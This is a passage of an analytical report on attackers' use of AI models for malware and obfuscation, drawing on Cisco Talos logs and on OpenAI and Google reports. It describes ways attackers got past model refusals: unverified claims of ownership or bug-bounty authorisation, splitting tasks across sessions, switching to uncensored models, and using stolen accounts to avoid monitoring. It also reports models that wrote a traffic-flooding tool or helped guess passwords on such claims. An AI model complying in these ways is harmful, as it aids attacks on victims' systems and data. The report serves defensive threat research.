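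Cisco Talos found that most of the attackers got the models to comply, usually simply by saying they were allowed to do the work. Some claimed to own the equipment they were attacking. Others mentioned a contest or a company's bug bounty program, which pays people who report vulnerabilities. A few divided the work among several sessions or described it in neutral language. The models often complied without any proof of these claims.

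Talos does not describe any request to obfuscate malware, so its logs are only indirect evidence. But in some conversations, a short claim of ownership was enough to get help guessing passwords on a server. A model that helps with that would probably also rename variables for someone who made the same claim, since renaming variables is a far more ordinary request.

One user asked a model for a tool to flood websites with traffic, claiming to be testing a home network. The model wrote the basic tool and began to object only later, when the user's questions suggested that the tool was controlling many other people's devices. By then the user apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The project needed constant repairs, and a late objection can still limit a project like that. It would be less useful against obfuscation, where the user may need only one answer.

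The logs also contain refusals, and Talos's conclusion that safeguards gave little protection is somewhat stronger than its examples support. Models asked several users for proof of permission before testing a company's systems. One refused to run an exploit against a live website or create a fake form for collecting passwords. The user it refused got help with attacks in other conversations after claiming to own the site or server. Talos does not say how many requests the models refused, so readers cannot calculate how often the models complied.

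In the student competition described in the previous section, claims of authorisation made refusals more likely, whereas in Talos's logs they often worked. One possible reason is that an attacker can keep trying. If a model refused half of such requests and each attempt were independent, a user who made five attempts would have a 97% chance of getting at least one answer. The models and tasks also differed.

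### The move to uncensored models

Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. The first model refused. After spending a long time trying to persuade it, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. Uncensored models have little or no refusal training, often because somebody has removed it from an open model.

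In at least one case, this attacker's AI agent went on to copy an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. It also prepared a withdrawal. The refusal had delayed the attacker but had not prevented the data theft.

It is unclear how many attackers make this switch. Google's evidence suggests that in early 2026 many still preferred commercial models. An underground service called Xanthorox advertised its own private AI for writing malware, but Google found that it ran on several commercial and other third-party products, including Gemini. Google closed the accounts involved. It reports that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones.

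Some attackers put considerable effort into getting access to those models. Google's May report describes services that provide anonymous access to premium models, and automated systems that register new accounts as old ones run out. Axios reports that some of the attackers in Talos's logs appeared to be using stolen business accounts. Stolen accounts make monitoring harder, because the account's previous activity may come from a software company with good reasons to obfuscate code.

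OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may also use different models at different stages of an operation. Someone could develop malware with a capable hosted assistant and obfuscate it with an uncensored model or a free tool, so the assistant's provider would never see a request for obfuscation.

### Why the accounts differ

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", while Talos concluded ten months later that safeguards did little. Both can be right, because the attackers in Talos's logs seldom needed to make an openly malicious request, and the developer in OpenAI's main case got useful code after ChatGPT had refused such requests. OpenAI was also describing ChatGPT in 2025, whereas Talos studied coding assistants from several companies.

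An AI company can read the requests and answers in the accounts it investigates, and may be able to link accounts through registration details. But it rarely sees what happens to the code afterwards, and it might never notice an attacker whose requests all looked harmless. AI companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in showing that their safeguards work.

Talos could follow some attackers from one model to another and sometimes see what they stole. But it saw only people who had left their logs exposed, which careful attackers are less likely to do. People who gave up after a first refusal probably also left fewer traces, which would make safeguards look weaker than they are. Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products, so it benefits when companies don't rely on AI providers for protection. Nick Biasini of Talos acknowledged to Axios that the models are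 in "a tough spot", because they also have to support people whose job is to look for vulnerabilities or test defences.

Malware analysts have the finished program but usually not the conversation that produced it. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says that tidy comments and emoji can suggest that a model wrote a script. Compiling removes the comments, however, and Kaye finds it hard to tell whether a person or AI wrote custom obfuscation. Google could recognise the decoys in CANFAIL partly because the malware's author had left the model's comments in. A more careful author would have deleted them, so published cases probably underrepresent people who use models well.

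Researchers are more likely to recognise malware that contacts a model while it runs, because the malware must contain some means of doing so. In September 2026, Talos released a set of tools for finding and tracking malware with built-in AI (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). But someone who uses an assistant to obfuscate a program before releasing it need not leave any such trace.

### How much did attackers gain?

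The table lists the cases that involve obfuscation most directly, with ScopeCreep for comparison.

| Case | Model's part in the obfuscation | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking developer | ChatGPT supplied junk instructions and crypter code | Use outside ChatGPT unknown |
| ScopeCreep | None reported; the developer used Themida | Probably in circulation, with no sign of wide distribution |
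| Chinese-language accounts | Users asked ChatGPT about renaming functions and hiding text | Overlap with known phishing groups; effect of the obfuscation unknown |
| APT41 | Group asked Gemini about two obfuscation libraries | No result reported |
| PROMPTFLUX | Malware asked Gemini for rewritten copies | Could not compromise a victim |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | An unnamed model wrote decoy code | Attackers used both against Ukrainian organisations; effect of the decoys unknown |

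None of these cases includes a count of how many scanners detected the malware before and after obfuscation. The laboratory studies described earlier provide such figures, but for programs that researchers rewrote themselves.

OpenAI and Google have usually judged attackers' gains by whether a model gave them something new. OpenAI found no novel capabilities in its 2025 cases, and Google wrote in February 2026 that it had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve breakthroughs. But an attacker can benefit a good deal without gaining a new capability. Suppose a criminal needs two hours to disguise each new version of a program by hand, and an assistant cuts this to 20 minutes. The criminal can then release six versions in the time one used to take, and defenders may need a new signature for each.

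Later reports put more weight on speed and scale. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September 2026 that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. Cisco Talos found that the benefit depended heavily on skill. Novices could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but struggled to improve or maintain them. In one of its cases, a moderately skilled attacker used AI to turn public research on a vulnerability into an automated system. The attacker's target list had 9,180 entries, and the files Talos recovered included information stolen from 54 targets.

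Those gains came mainly from finding and attacking vulnerable systems. Obfuscation has less room for improvement because conventional tools are already available. Kaye still sees malware authors using these toolkits, some of which are advanced enough to make analysis very difficult.

Agents could change this by handling obfuscation as one step in a longer job. The November 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to groups of AI agents that work autonomously. Such a group could disguise a program, test it against a scanner and try again without a person requesting each step. This would give the provider of a hosted model more activity to monitor, but no provider would see the activity if the agents ran on an uncensored model on the attacker's own computers.
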